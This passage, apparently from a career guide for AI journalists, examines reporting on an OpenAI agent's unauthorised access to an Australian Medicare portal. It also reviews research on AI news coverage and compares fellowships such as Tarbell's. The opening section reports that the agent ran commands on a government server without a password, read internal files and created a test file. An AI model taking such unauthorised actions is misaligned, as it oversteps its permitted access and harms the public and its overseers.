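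Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), an article on a little-known technology site, tried to separate fact from allegation that same day. It treated the claim about writing files as the least supported part of the story. That was reasonable on the public evidence, but Albanese was right. ABC News later obtained the email OpenAI had sent the agency two weeks before his announcement, which disclosed more than OpenAI told the public. In it, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, then read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file.

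The email also makes Marles's assurance seem too strong, since security specialists would normally call a server compromised if an intruder could run commands on it. He also said that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data. Coker reported more carefully that there was no evidence so far of access to personal information and that investigations were continuing. A reporter should keep the words "no evidence", especially when the company under investigation helped look for that evidence.

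Describing the delay takes similar care. Novaknown counted 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, but it started from June 18, the US date, and ended on September 10, the Australian date. With Australian dates for both, the gap is 83 days. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, so it waited at least 29 days after it knew. It would therefore be wrong to write that OpenAI "hid the breach for three months." The government had delays too. The agency took about a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard only nine days after OpenAI sent it.

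OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that the company should have handled its response better. A week later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that OpenAI had delayed giving notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He conceded that it should have given notice much sooner, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the breach, but the public depended on the company to report itself.

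Several things remained unknown in November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government published 18 recommendations from its review but withheld the full report, and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. It also reports that he gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. In its apology, OpenAI linked the activity to four Australian bodies, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed access to at least five government websites. It had also warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, any of which could lead to another story.

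Xinhua called the incident a breach of "the nation's universal healthcare system", and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) referred in its headline to a "health system database". Readers could take either phrase to mean patient records. "Accessed a public website" would understate what happened, and "hack" is a fair short word for it. The evidence supports saying that an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics, ran commands on its server and read some internal files, and that neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it saw patient records.

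"Rogue" is harder to justify. Marles said the agent had "scaled the fence", which is easy to picture but suggests an intention that nobody has established. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles that 15 English-language outlets published between 2022 and 2024. It found that descriptions of AI as having a human-like mind were present but not dominant. They varied more between outlets than between regions, which suggests that an editor's house style can make a difference.

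Imprecise wording can also matter long after a story is published. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that many of the sources in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms from AI, are newspaper articles. An exaggerated headline could therefore be used as evidence in a risk assessment.

### Does coverage lean towards hype or alarm?

Older research mostly found that industry shaped how the news covered AI. In the Reuters Institute's 2018 study, a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Later work complicated that finding. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The study found more tension and uncertainty about AI than the usual complaint of hype suggests.

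Recent studies of American news also find cautious coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US daily newspapers, found that they emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) labels 12,924 articles from 12 outlets by moral, positive or negative tone, and industry, and reports a cautionary bias in North American coverage. A newspaper could show this bias entirely through stories about chatbots giving bad advice, without expressing alarm about extinction.

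Business coverage can be quite different. Researchers hand-coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies for the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), and rated 47 percent positive and 32 percent neutral. They recommended more coverage of companies that don't use AI and of the technology's limits. The Danish results are compatible with the American ones, because an article about a firm adopting new software usually quotes people who chose to buy it.

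Who gets quoted seems to affect the tone. *Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools. The absence of critics may not have caused the difference, since reporters may seek fewer outside views for a minor product story. *AI hype in journalism*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of academic articles, reports that journalists covering automation used to rely on government officials and administrators, but turned to technology executives once "AI" became the dominant way to describe the subject.

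A few executives and companies get most of the attention. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-analysis firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles from 2025 in 37 countries and regions. In that sample, OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic received 4 percent. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman received 33 percent of the coverage and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received 4 percent. These figures measure the amount of coverage, much of which may have been critical.

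The choice of articles can distort any of these results. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) includes 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts, nearly two-thirds of them from the United States. The Guardian published 38 percent of the British articles, so a finding about "the British press" would depend heavily on one newspaper. Because the sample is made up of negative stories, it also can't show how common they are. Testing whether donors influence coverage would require a study that compares funded reporters with unfunded ones.

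### What a reporter can learn on the job

The Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series offers courses for reporters and editors on any beat. Experienced technology journalists teach what AI is, how it works and how to spot stories, from breaking news to long investigations, while avoiding hype and "unnecessary alarmism". The center recommends the series to people new to the subject and encourages experienced journalists to apply for its fellowships and grants. That suggests it thinks a good reporter can learn about AI more easily than an AI expert can learn investigative reporting. The Information likewise didn't ask for a background in technology when hiring its OpenAI reporter, and Tarbell trains its fellows before placing them in newsrooms.

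The Medicare story supports this view. A reporter needed to know that running commands on a server is more serious than downloading a table, and a security specialist could have explained that in ten minutes. The rest was ordinary reporting, such as getting hold of the email, comparing it with the public statements and checking the dates. Reporters can also learn the companies' histories, the vocabulary and the layout of a system card as they go.

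Statistics is worth studying beforehand, because a reporter who doesn't understand sample sizes or baselines won't know which questions to ask about a safety test. Programming takes longer to learn and matters most to reporters who want to test an AI system themselves or analyse large amounts of data. The Pulitzer Center offers separate grants for reporting that uses machine learning, and past recipients have mapped gold mines in the Amazon and predicted which Texas oil wells their owners would abandon. The center also publishes the methods behind projects it supports, so reporters who know how to code can reuse them.

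## Which routes lead into the beat?

The AI beat is too new for many reporters to have started their careers on it. One of the longer-serving reporters, Hayden Field, senior AI reporter at the technology site The Verge, has covered AI for six years, partly at CNBC, according to *Hayden Field*, a profile from SABEW, an association of business journalists. Others have come from different beats, from laboratories and policy jobs, or through freelance work and newsletters.

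### Moving from another beat

Sigal Samuel was religion editor at The Atlantic before she joined Vox, where she writes about AI, neuroscience and the ethical problems they raise, according to Interfaith America's *Sigal Samuel*. Lee V. Gaines covered education for public radio stations in Illinois and Indiana. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation focused on digital technology, chose her in January 2026 for its Reporters in Residence programme to report on AI in schools and universities. Adam Mahoney, the national climate and environment reporter at the American outlet Capital B News, became one of the Pulitzer Center's AI fellows that September. His group covers subjects including the rapid building of data centres, which a climate reporter already has reason to follow.

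This is probably the cheapest route, because a staff reporter keeps a salary while learning the subject. Contacts from the old beat also remain useful. Gaines has spent years talking to people in schools, so she can find out whether a school's AI tutor works without a source at OpenAI. The main drawback is the time it takes, which an editor has to approve. An editor with only one education reporter may not want to lose half of her week to AI.

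Reporters who take this route still need months to develop sources inside the AI companies, so it suits reporting on AI's effects better than investigating, say, safety testing at Anthropic.

### Coming from technical or policy work

Celia Ford earned a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of California, Berkeley. GBH's *Celia Ford* lists three later reporting fellowships, at The Open Notebook, WIRED and Vox. She now covers AI at Transformer, a publication that belongs to the Tarbell Center. According to Transformer, her WIRED post was a Mass Media Fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a programme that places scientists in newsrooms for a summer. Ford could already read a research paper, but she still held three temporary posts before her present job.

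Karen Hao writes on her website that she "came to media via Silicon Valley". She became senior AI editor at MIT Technology Review and then covered American and Chinese technology companies for the Wall Street Journal, according to Science Friday's *Karen Hao*. She also helped create the Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight courses, and she now freelances, gives talks and works on other projects. Her 2025 bestseller on OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, is sharply critical of the company, so a background in the industry doesn't necessarily make a reporter sympathetic to it.

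People also come to the beat from policy and advocacy. Jasmine Sun, the New York Times's new AI newsletter writer, used to be an AI policy researcher. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, used to run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to that movement. They start with contacts and an understanding of the arguments, which a newcomer might need a year to acquire. But they may have to report on former colleagues, and readers are entitled to know about the connection.

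Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, deals with this by publishing his sources of income since 2008. His *Disclosure Statement* includes his work for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and a paid engineering internship at Google in 2010. He also names the three companies in which he owns individual shares and promises not to cover them while he holds those shares. Few reporters disclose as much, and his statement would be a good model for anyone who arrives from an AI company or a campaign group.

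Lee's path also shows that technical training and journalism can overlap. He was a staff writer at Cato before he studied computer science at Princeton, and he kept writing while studying there. After finishing his master's in 2010, he worked at the technology site Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox, according to his *About Me*.

For an engineer at an AI company, the biggest drawback of moving into journalism is likely to be the pay cut. Vox pays its fellows $74,340 for the year, far less than the leading AI companies pay experienced engineers. For a researcher used to a university stipend, the same sum may be a raise. Some of the programmes don't require applicants to have worked in a newsroom. Tarbell's call for its 2026 fellows, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, described experience in journalism, technical research or AI governance as a plus but not a requirement.

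### Freelancing

Varsha Bansal worked for two Indian business newspapers, The Economic Times and Mint, before she went freelance. She has since written about AI and its effects on workers for WIRED, The Guardian, Time and others. In 2022 she was in the Pulitzer Center's first group of AI fellows. She held a Knight-Bagehot Fellowship at Columbia University in 2024–25, and Omidyar Network chose her as a resident for 2026. These programmes gave her periods of steadier support, but she had to win each one separately.

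At least seven of Omidyar's nine residents for 2026 had worked for news organisations before going independent. Marty Swant had spent more than a decade on staff at Digiday, Forbes, the Associated Press and elsewhere. The programme requires five years of published reporting, so its residents are more experienced than freelancers in general. Even so, their careers suggest that freelancing on AI works better for people who already know some editors than for people starting their first job.

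Freelance income is hard to predict. In 2023 Asterisk magazine paid Lee about $3,000 for an article on the state of technology journalism. The average American journalist earns a little over $60,000 a year, according to government figures cited by Poynter (2026), a journalism training institute. A freelancer would have to sell about 20 articles at Asterisk's rate to match that, and would still have to pay for health insurance and travel. Few people can report 20 substantial AI stories in a year, so most freelancers need another source of money. In 2009, for example, Lee got about half of his income from Princeton, a quarter from web development and less than a tenth from Ars Technica.

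### Starting a newsletter

A reporter can publish a newsletter without an editor's approval. Substack, the best-known platform, is free to start and takes 10 percent of each paid subscription. The time it takes to find enough paying readers is a bigger obstacle than the fee.

Lee left Ars Technica in 2021 and spent about 18 months on an economics newsletter before he started *Understanding AI* in March 2023. It was free until he began charging $8 a month or $75 a year for some posts, a change he announced in *I just activated paid subscriptions and would love your support*. In November 2024, he told readers in *1,000 true fans* that the newsletter was financially viable. By then he had been writing newsletters full-time for more than three years, and he had built a reputation at three well-known outlets before that.

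The business was still fragile in June 2026. In the comments on an Understanding AI post about advertising, a reader calculated that the newsletter would bring in about $215,000 a year if 1 percent of its 273,000 readers paid $79 annually. Lee replied that fewer than 1 percent paid, many of them at a discount, and that the money had to cover two salaries. Neither he nor his colleague earned more than $100,000 from the newsletter, and he thought both could make significantly more in other work. He was trying advertisements because the newsletter needed more revenue to last, but he ruled out companies he was likely to cover, which excludes some of the businesses most likely to want to reach his readers.

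A newsletter with a smaller audience can bring in more money. Marisa Kabas started *The Handbasket*, a politics newsletter, while freelancing. It has about 31,000 subscribers, roughly a ninth of Lee's readership, but about 4,100 of them pay, and it grosses more than $300,000 a year. Kabas is known for her aggressive reporting on the congressman George Santos. Poynter also describes Isaac Saul, who wrote his political newsletter, *Tangle*, before and after work for almost two years, then left his job. *Tangle* now has 12 full-time employees.

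Most independent journalists do much worse. Project C, which trains journalists to work for themselves, surveyed 43 who mainly make videos and found that 56 percent didn't earn enough to live on. Just over half were drawing on savings. In a second study, which also included people working in other formats, only three respondents could live entirely on this work. Both surveys are small and neither is specifically about AI, but Lee's experience gives little reason to think AI writers are an exception.

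A newsletter may be more useful as proof of ability than as a business. Sun's newsletter on AI and Silicon Valley culture helped her become known before the Times hired her, and Vox accepts newsletters as evidence of writing experience. A newsletter written alongside a paid job can serve that purpose without using up the writer's savings.

### Taking a journalism degree

Sylvia Varnham O'Regan, from Wellington, New Zealand, earned a master's from Columbia Journalism School in 2017. She later worked at The Information, where she broke stories about the Trump administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. She now freelances in New York and was another of Omidyar's 2026 residents.

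A master's programme generally takes one or two years. Students may have to pay tuition as well as give up a salary, so it can easily be the most expensive route, apart from a long, unsuccessful attempt to start a newsletter. Students get contacts, practice under experienced editors, and time to learn how to find records and conduct interviews. That could suit someone with no published work or a specialist who has never interviewed a hostile source.

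Employers don't insist on a degree. Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, the notice for the residency, states that applicants don't need a degree of any kind, and Vox doesn't list one among its requirements. Varnham O'Regan's scoops at The Information would probably impress an editor more than her degree from nearly a decade ago, though the degree may have helped her get that job.

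### What editors ask to see

Applicants usually need work samples and a clear idea of what they would report next. Standards for the samples vary. Vox asks for one to three, which may be journalism, research papers or reports, and counts college papers as writing experience. According to Vox Media's *Future Perfect Fellow*, the editors are looking for "evidence of original thinking and writing skill". An AI researcher who has written a clear technical report could therefore compete with someone who has written for a student newspaper.

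Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy, is stricter and requires applicants to link to three works published in the past three years. *Call for Applications* (Jahangir, 2026) excludes dissertations, class assignments, social media posts and research papers that have not been formally published. At least one sample must have been written in English, because the editors want evidence of the applicant's own command of the language. The samples don't have to be about technology policy, but they must show that the applicant can explain a complex subject.

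Omidyar asks applicants for three samples and a statement of under 1,000 words describing the proposed stories in as much detail as possible. They must also have published freelance work in the previous 12 months. A good proposal might name a company, the documents that could show what it did and the people affected, rather than express only a vague interest in "AI and society".

Staff jobs like those at Semafor and The Information also call for senior sources, and a newcomer can't show they have those with a writing sample. Fellowships help partly by giving people paid time to develop those sources.

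### Fellowships and grants for reporting on AI

The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowship supports reporters in many countries where few other programmes operate. Its first four groups included 35 fellows, who reported in 29 countries on subjects such as welfare algorithms and gig workers who unknowingly helped train AI used for repression. Nine more began in September 2026. They include freelancers in Jordan, Colombia, Spain and Kenya, an editor in Indonesia and the head of an investigative centre in Malawi.

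Fellows receive up to $25,000 over ten months, along with mentors and training in auditing algorithms and investigating with publicly available images and data. Besides the investigation and the impact plan, each fellow must write up the methods so that other reporters can repeat them. The stipend is at most $2,500 a month, about half what an average American journalist earns. It can be a generous addition for a staff reporter whose newsroom keeps paying a salary, but a freelancer in an expensive city would need other work, which takes time away from the investigation.

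Omidyar Network pays better but for a shorter time. Its 2026 residents received $8,000 a month from mid-January to mid-July and $2,000 for travel, or $50,000 in all. They had to publish about one piece a month, speak to Omidyar's staff roughly twice a month and attend a gathering in Washington or San Francisco if they could travel. Omidyar Network chose nine people, although it had planned to take up to five.

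Reporters in Omidyar Network's residency must sell their own stories to outlets, so they still face a freelancer's usual rejections, but a rejected pitch doesn't stop the monthly payment. Omidyar has no say over what they write, but it favours applicants whose beats match its interests, including competition in the technology industry, workers' power and the rules that govern technology. A reporter who wants to spend six months on whether AI could escape human control might find a better match elsewhere. Applicants can expect the next round to open in October 2026, according to Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program*.

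Vox's Future Perfect section hired for three one-year fellowships beginning in July 2026. The fellows are full-time employees with benefits and union representation, and they work with editors and mentors in New York or Washington. Future Perfect is partly inspired by effective altruism, and its subjects include global poverty, animal welfare and catastrophic risks as well as AI. A grant pays for the positions, but Vox Media doesn't name the donor in its notice. Applicants have to explain how Future Perfect's approach differs from other publications', which may put off reporters who don't want a beat with a mission.

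The Tech Policy Press fellowship is part-time and open to people anywhere in the world. It pays $10,000 for a year, and fellows write at least one piece a month, which works out to at most about $833 a piece. That isn't enough to live on in London or New York, but a lawyer or researcher could do the fellowship alongside a main job and finish with a dozen published articles. Ramsha Jahangir, a former fellow, is now the publication's deputy editor. More than 2,000 people applied for eight to ten places in the previous round, so at most one in 200 succeeded.

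Some universities run fellowships open to experienced journalists covering any subject. Knight-Wallace fellows spend the academic year in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with a $90,000 stipend and health insurance, according to Wallace House's *Announcing the 2026-2027 Knight-Wallace Journalism Fellows*. Applicants need at least five years' experience and must currently work in journalism. American journalists have until February 1, 2027 to apply for the following year, according to Wallace House's *Apply*. The O'Brien Fellowship at Marquette University in Milwaukee funds investigative projects. Most of its 2026–27 fellows receive $75,000 for nine months, plus money for research, travel and housing, Marquette Today reported. Either fellowship could suit a reporter moving to AI from another beat, but applicants would compete with people proposing stories on other subjects.

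The table compares the main options. The Tarbell Center's terms are for its 2027–28 fellowship, and those for Tech Policy Press are for 2027.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Works for | Location | Who can apply | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Fellowship | 3 months' training and 9 months' placement | $75,000–$120,000; senior fellows $115,000–$135,000 | Host newsroom | Hong Kong, London and five US cities | Journalists and subject experts, usually with the right to work locally | Training assignments, then reporting for the newsroom |
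| Pulitzer Center AI Accountability Fellowship | 10 months | Up to $25,000 | Own outlet, as staff or freelancer | Worldwide | Experienced journalists | Investigation, account of methods and impact plan |
| Omidyar Reporters in Residence | 6 months | $48,000 plus $2,000 for travel | Self | Remote | Freelancers with 5 years' published reporting and permission to work in the US | About one piece a month |
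| Vox Future Perfect Fellowship | 1 year | $74,340 plus benefits | Vox Media | New York or Washington | Emerging, early-career and mid-career writers | Regular articles for Future Perfect |
| Tech Policy Press Fellowship | 12 months, part-time | $10,000 | Self, as a contractor | Remote, worldwide | Mid-career journalists, researchers, lawyers and policy professionals | At least one piece a month |
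| Knight-Wallace Fellowship | Academic year | $90,000 plus health insurance | No newsroom | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Working journalists with 5 years' experience | Own research, with workshops |

Only Tarbell and Vox offer a newcomer something close to an ordinary reporting job, with a full-time income and daily contact with editors. Omidyar pays more per month than Vox, but its residents must cover costs that an employer would normally share, such as health insurance, and find more work after six months. The other programmes suit people who already have an outlet, a second income or an established career.

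Reporting grants are a smaller commitment. According to Omidyar Network (2025), its Tech Journalism Fund gives U.S.-based staff reporters and freelancers $5,000 to $25,000 for a project, and the published work must credit the fund. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* that Tarbell's reporting grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000 in early 2026 and were open to experienced journalists worldwide. Both can pay for the reporter's time as well as expenses, which matters most to freelancers.

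### Fellowships for building AI tools

The OpenAI-backed fellowships at the Lenfest Institute are for building tools, not for reporting on AI. One fellow, EJ Fox, is an AI engineer at NEWSWELL, a group of local news outlets at Arizona State University. According to the Lenfest Institute's *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight*, he leads development of Newskick, a tool that automates parts of print production for newspapers with very small staffs. He found that AI models could shorten an 800-word story to fit a 500-word space but made poor choices when laying out a whole newspaper.

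Fox calls himself "the computer person" in the newsroom, and his job would suit a programmer who likes newspapers. A reporter would learn a good deal from it about where AI models fail. But someone who wants to investigate AI companies would end the year with software to show an editor and still need published stories.

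## How does the Tarbell Fellowship work?

The Tarbell Fellowship combines summer training with a nine-month newsroom placement. Its terms have changed a lot since 2022. The first fellows could write about global poverty, worked mostly remotely and received at most $50,000. Those who start in 2027 will cover only AI, and the most experienced will receive up to $135,000.

### Origins

Cillian Crosson founded the fellowship in 2022, according to Tarbell's fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects. He had also co-founded Training for Good, which helped people into policy and journalism careers where it thought they could do the most good. The fellowship began as one of Training for Good's projects, alongside another on European technology policy.

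In a September post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cillian_ and Training for Good (2022) invited journalists "intent on improving the world" to apply for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship. Fellows would cover subjects that could affect billions of people, such as global poverty and existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future). The programme was for people with up to five years' experience, though mid-career professionals moving into journalism could also apply. Fellows would spend two weeks in Oxford in March 2023 and then work mostly remotely for the rest of the year.

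Training for Good expected its graduates to take an "impact-focused perspective" into major newsrooms. The organisers evidently hoped to train good reporters and also to influence which subjects those newsrooms covered.

The fellowship is almost certainly named after Ida Tarbell, the American journalist who exposed the business practices of John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil Company. She is a good model for beginners. Weinberg (1998) recounts in *Ida Tarbell* that she had few of the skills of an investigative reporter when she started at a religious magazine in 1880, 22 years before the Standard Oil exposé.

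### The move to AI

For the second round, which began in March 2024, Tarbell narrowed the programme's subject to emerging technologies, especially AI. In its call for applicants, it warned that researchers could lose control of advanced systems and that malicious people could use them as weapons, and it argued that these dangers received much less attention than they deserved. But it also asked for people who wanted to find the truth of a story even when that truth contradicted their beliefs.

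The description of the ideal applicant has become more neutral. In the call for 2025, Tarbell wanted people who were "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* asked for people who were thinking deeply about what very powerful AI would mean. The current description, on the Tarbell Center's fellowship page, requires only an interest in covering AI. A reporter who thought the danger exaggerated could reasonably have felt unwelcome in 2025, despite Tarbell's policy of ignoring ideology when it selects fellows. The newer wording gives that reporter less reason to stay away, but it doesn't show how Tarbell treats sceptics who apply.

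### How many people get in

Tarbell chose seven fellows from more than 950 applicants in its first round, or fewer than one in 135. In a July 2024 job advertisement for a program manager, Tarbell described a pool of more than 1,000 fellowship candidates. The Washington Examiner counted seven fellows in the 2024 group, which would put the acceptance rate at no more than about 0.7 percent. It counted 16 fellows in 2025.

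Applicant numbers for the later rounds don't appear to be public. The number of places more than doubled in 2025, which should have improved the odds of getting in, but better-known hosts and higher pay have probably attracted more applicants. It is reasonable to assume that the chance of success is a few percent at best.

These three groups add up to 30 fellows, but Tarbell counted only 25 placements by September 2025 on its fundraising page. The difference may be partly due to early fellows who freelanced instead of joining a newsroom. Tarbell planned to take 20 fellows in 2026, including five senior ones, and hoped to add partners such as the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal.

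Tarbell's longer-term goals have grown even faster. In an earlier appeal on the donation site Every.org, it aimed to support 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029. By 2025, it had raised the goal to 10,000 stories by 2030. Marcus Abramovitch donated through Manifund despite worrying that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and hadn't been very cost-effective in doing so. He admitted that he hadn't done many calculations.

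### Applying for 2027–28

Applications for the 2027–28 Tarbell Fellowship opened on September 28, 2026 and closed on November 22. Applicants who advance will take a work test in December or January.

The application probably doesn't take very long. In the 2024 round, the form took about an hour for anyone who already had a CV and writing samples. It asked for short essays and one to three samples of 500 to 2,000 words. Tarbell's staff graded the samples that year without knowing who had written them, which helps applicants who write well but have never worked for a famous newspaper.

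If an applicant does well in the test, Tarbell will interview her in January or February, and newsrooms will interview her in February or March. Tarbell matches fellows with newsrooms. Editors have a say because they meet candidates before the final selection in late March, but they meet only those Tarbell puts forward. A strong candidate could presumably miss out if no editor needs someone with her background.

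She would then have about ten weeks to leave her job before training begins on June 7, 2027. The training and placement are both full-time, and Tarbell advises against combining the fellowship with a degree or another training programme. The training is remote and lasts until August 6. A summit follows, provisionally from August 16 to 20, and Tarbell pays for travel and accommodation. She would start work in a newsroom in September and finish in May 2028.

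A journalist who gives up a permanent job for a nine-month placement takes a considerable risk. She might ask her employer for a year's leave before accepting. A freelancer or recent graduate has much less to lose.

### What the training teaches

The course, AI Journalism Fundamentals, teaches fellows about both AI and journalism through a curriculum written for the programme, guest lectures and graded assignments. In 2024 the AI part covered how the technology works and how governments and companies try to control it. Tarbell also expected the manager it hired that year to run sessions on reporting skills and add material that would better prepare fellows for their newsrooms.

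The time fellows spend on the course has increased several times over. In the 2024 round, Tarbell planned eight weeks at about ten hours a week, or 80 hours. The 2027 course will last nine weeks, and at 35 hours a week it would take 315 hours. That is enough time to learn to read a system card and practise on several research papers. It is also long enough for the choice of lecturers to matter, because a fellow who is new to AI may adopt the assumptions of the first experts she meets.

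At the summit, fellows attend workshops, hear guest speakers and meet people in the field. Tarbell first held it in Oxford for two weeks and then moved it to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it lasts one week. The move put fellows much closer to the companies they report on, and sources they meet in person may be more willing to take their calls later.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows have interviewed, has given some evidence that the preparation works. He wrote on Manifund that they had read the paper they were asking about, made far fewer factual errors than other journalists he had dealt with, and pressed him on the limits of his work. He wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and he belongs to the field that many of its donors want to help. We also can't tell from his observations how much was due to the course and how much to Tarbell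 choosing good people.

### Working in a host newsroom

People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows report to those outlets' editors, not Tarbell. The Verge, which belongs to Vox Media, has treated fellows largely as junior employees. The Washington Examiner, which is critical of the programme, acknowledges that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's. Tarbell has a firewall policy that bars it from directing coverage.

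Placement details vary between outlets. Before accepting a placement, a fellow should find out whether Tarbell or the newsroom will be her legal employer, since that can affect her health insurance, holidays and taxes. She should also ask whether the newsroom's lawyers and insurance would protect her if a company sued over a story.

In the 2025 round, Tarbell offered to pay for placement extensions of up to 24 months if both the fellow and the newsroom wanted one, and some fellows have accepted 12 more months of funding. An extension gives a reporter time to finish a long investigation and use sources she has only recently won over. It also lets the newsroom delay deciding whether to hire her with its own money.

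Placements can also end early. Semafor took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani, Semafor's media editor, disclosed this in his report on the programme but gave no reason. Too little is known about the episode to judge Tarbell or the fellow by it, but it shows that a fellow can leave a placement with no published work from it to show other editors.

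### Which newsrooms have taken fellows

The table combines several partial lists from Tarbell with Tani's reporting and a job notice from the National Association of Hispanic Journalists, *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship* (2025). Most of the 2025 names come from a list that Tarbell published before those placements began, so one or two placements may not have happened.

| Year placements began | Host newsrooms |
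|---|---|
| 2023 | Time (three fellows) and Coda; another fellow freelanced with the New Yorker |
| 2024 | Ars Technica, Euractiv, The Information, Lawfare, MIT Technology Review, Time |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, ChinaTalk, The Dispatch, Euractiv, The Guardian, The Information, Lawfare, Los Angeles Times, MIT Technology Review, NBC News, Platformer, Semafor (briefly), South China Morning Post, Time, Understanding AI, The Verge |

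The hosts for 2026 are harder to establish. Tarbell's fellowship page lists CBS News and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism among its past hosts, without giving years. It also shows the logos of partners including NPR, The Seattle Times, Scientific American, Fortune, TechCrunch and CNBC, but these partners may not all have hosted fellows. NPR, for example, also has an institutional grant from Tarbell, which could explain its logo.

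A fellow's year depends heavily on the host publication. At Bloomberg or The Guardian, she can learn from specialists on other desks, and her stories reach a large audience. A newsletter such as Understanding AI or ChinaTalk has far fewer staff, so a fellow may get closer attention from an experienced writer and more freedom to pursue technical subjects. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, would suit someone interested in policy better than someone who wants to investigate companies.

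Vincent Chow was a fellow at the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong, which gives the programme a base for reporting on Chinese AI. Nilesh Christopher went to the Los Angeles Times, and Aisha Down went to The Guardian. Harry Booth was a fellow at Time, where he is now one of five AI correspondents.

### The right to work

As of September 2026, Tarbell's partner newsrooms were in Hong Kong, London, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco, Seattle and Washington. The fellowship is therefore mainly for people who can already work legally in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong. Tarbell would like to sponsor visas, but warns that it seldom does and that the host newsroom must agree. Sponsorship usually involves fees and paperwork that few editors would want to take on for a nine-month post.

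The previous round seemed more open to applicants from other countries. A notice on the British careers site Journo Resources, *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship, Tarbell Center*, invited applicants from around the world and offered help with visas in some cases. Tarbell held information sessions at times that suited people in Asia and Africa. Its 2024 and 2025 host lists included Euractiv, based in Brussels, but the current list includes no city in the European Union.

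The London reporter in the example would not need a visa if she is British, but she could compete only for the London places. A reporter in Nairobi could do the summer course from home, but she would need a visa to join a newsroom in September. She would have a better chance with the Pulitzer Center's fellowship or one of Tarbell's reporting grants, which are open to journalists worldwide.

### What fellows are paid

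Tarbell pays more to fellows in expensive cities, and in the latest round the pay of ordinary fellows also depends on their experience.

| Round | Fellows | Senior fellows | Experience required of senior fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Up to $50,000 | None advertised | – |
| 2024 | $35,000–$50,000 | None advertised | – |
| 2025 | Up to $50,000 | None advertised | – |
| 2026–27 | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 | 5 years |
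| 2027–28 | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 | 7 years |

The 2025 stipend figure comes from the call for applicants. By that September, Tarbell was telling donors that stipends went up to $70,000, so some fellows may have received more than the call offered.

Between the last two rounds, the lowest stipend rose by 25 percent and the highest for an ordinary fellow by 50 percent. The lowest is now more than the average American journalist's salary of a little over $60,000, which makes the fellowship realistic for people without savings or family support. Tarbell can afford these stipends because of its donors, chiefly Coefficient Giving. Newsrooms that later want to hire fellows may struggle to match the pay, particularly outside the big national outlets.

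The increase in the stipend since 2025 may be smaller than it looks. The 2025 stipend of $50,000 covered the nine-month placement, which came to about $5,600 a month. If the new minimum of $75,000 also covers the summer training, it comes to $6,250 a month over 12 months, an increase of about 12 percent. Applicants may want to check whether payments begin in June or September.

Tarbell also changed the eligibility rule for senior fellows. For 2026–27, it required five years of relevant experience in journalism or AI. It now requires at least seven years of professional experience, and *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) reports that the senior places go to the fellows with the strongest records. The London reporter, who has six years of experience, could have been a senior fellow in the previous round but can't be one now. She may not lose money, because an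 ordinary fellow can now earn up to $120,000, more than the old senior maximum.

During the training, senior fellows in 2026–27 spent about five extra hours a week helping with workshops and mentoring the other fellows. This suits a programme that mixes experienced reporters with technical specialists who have never worked in a newsroom.

### Residencies

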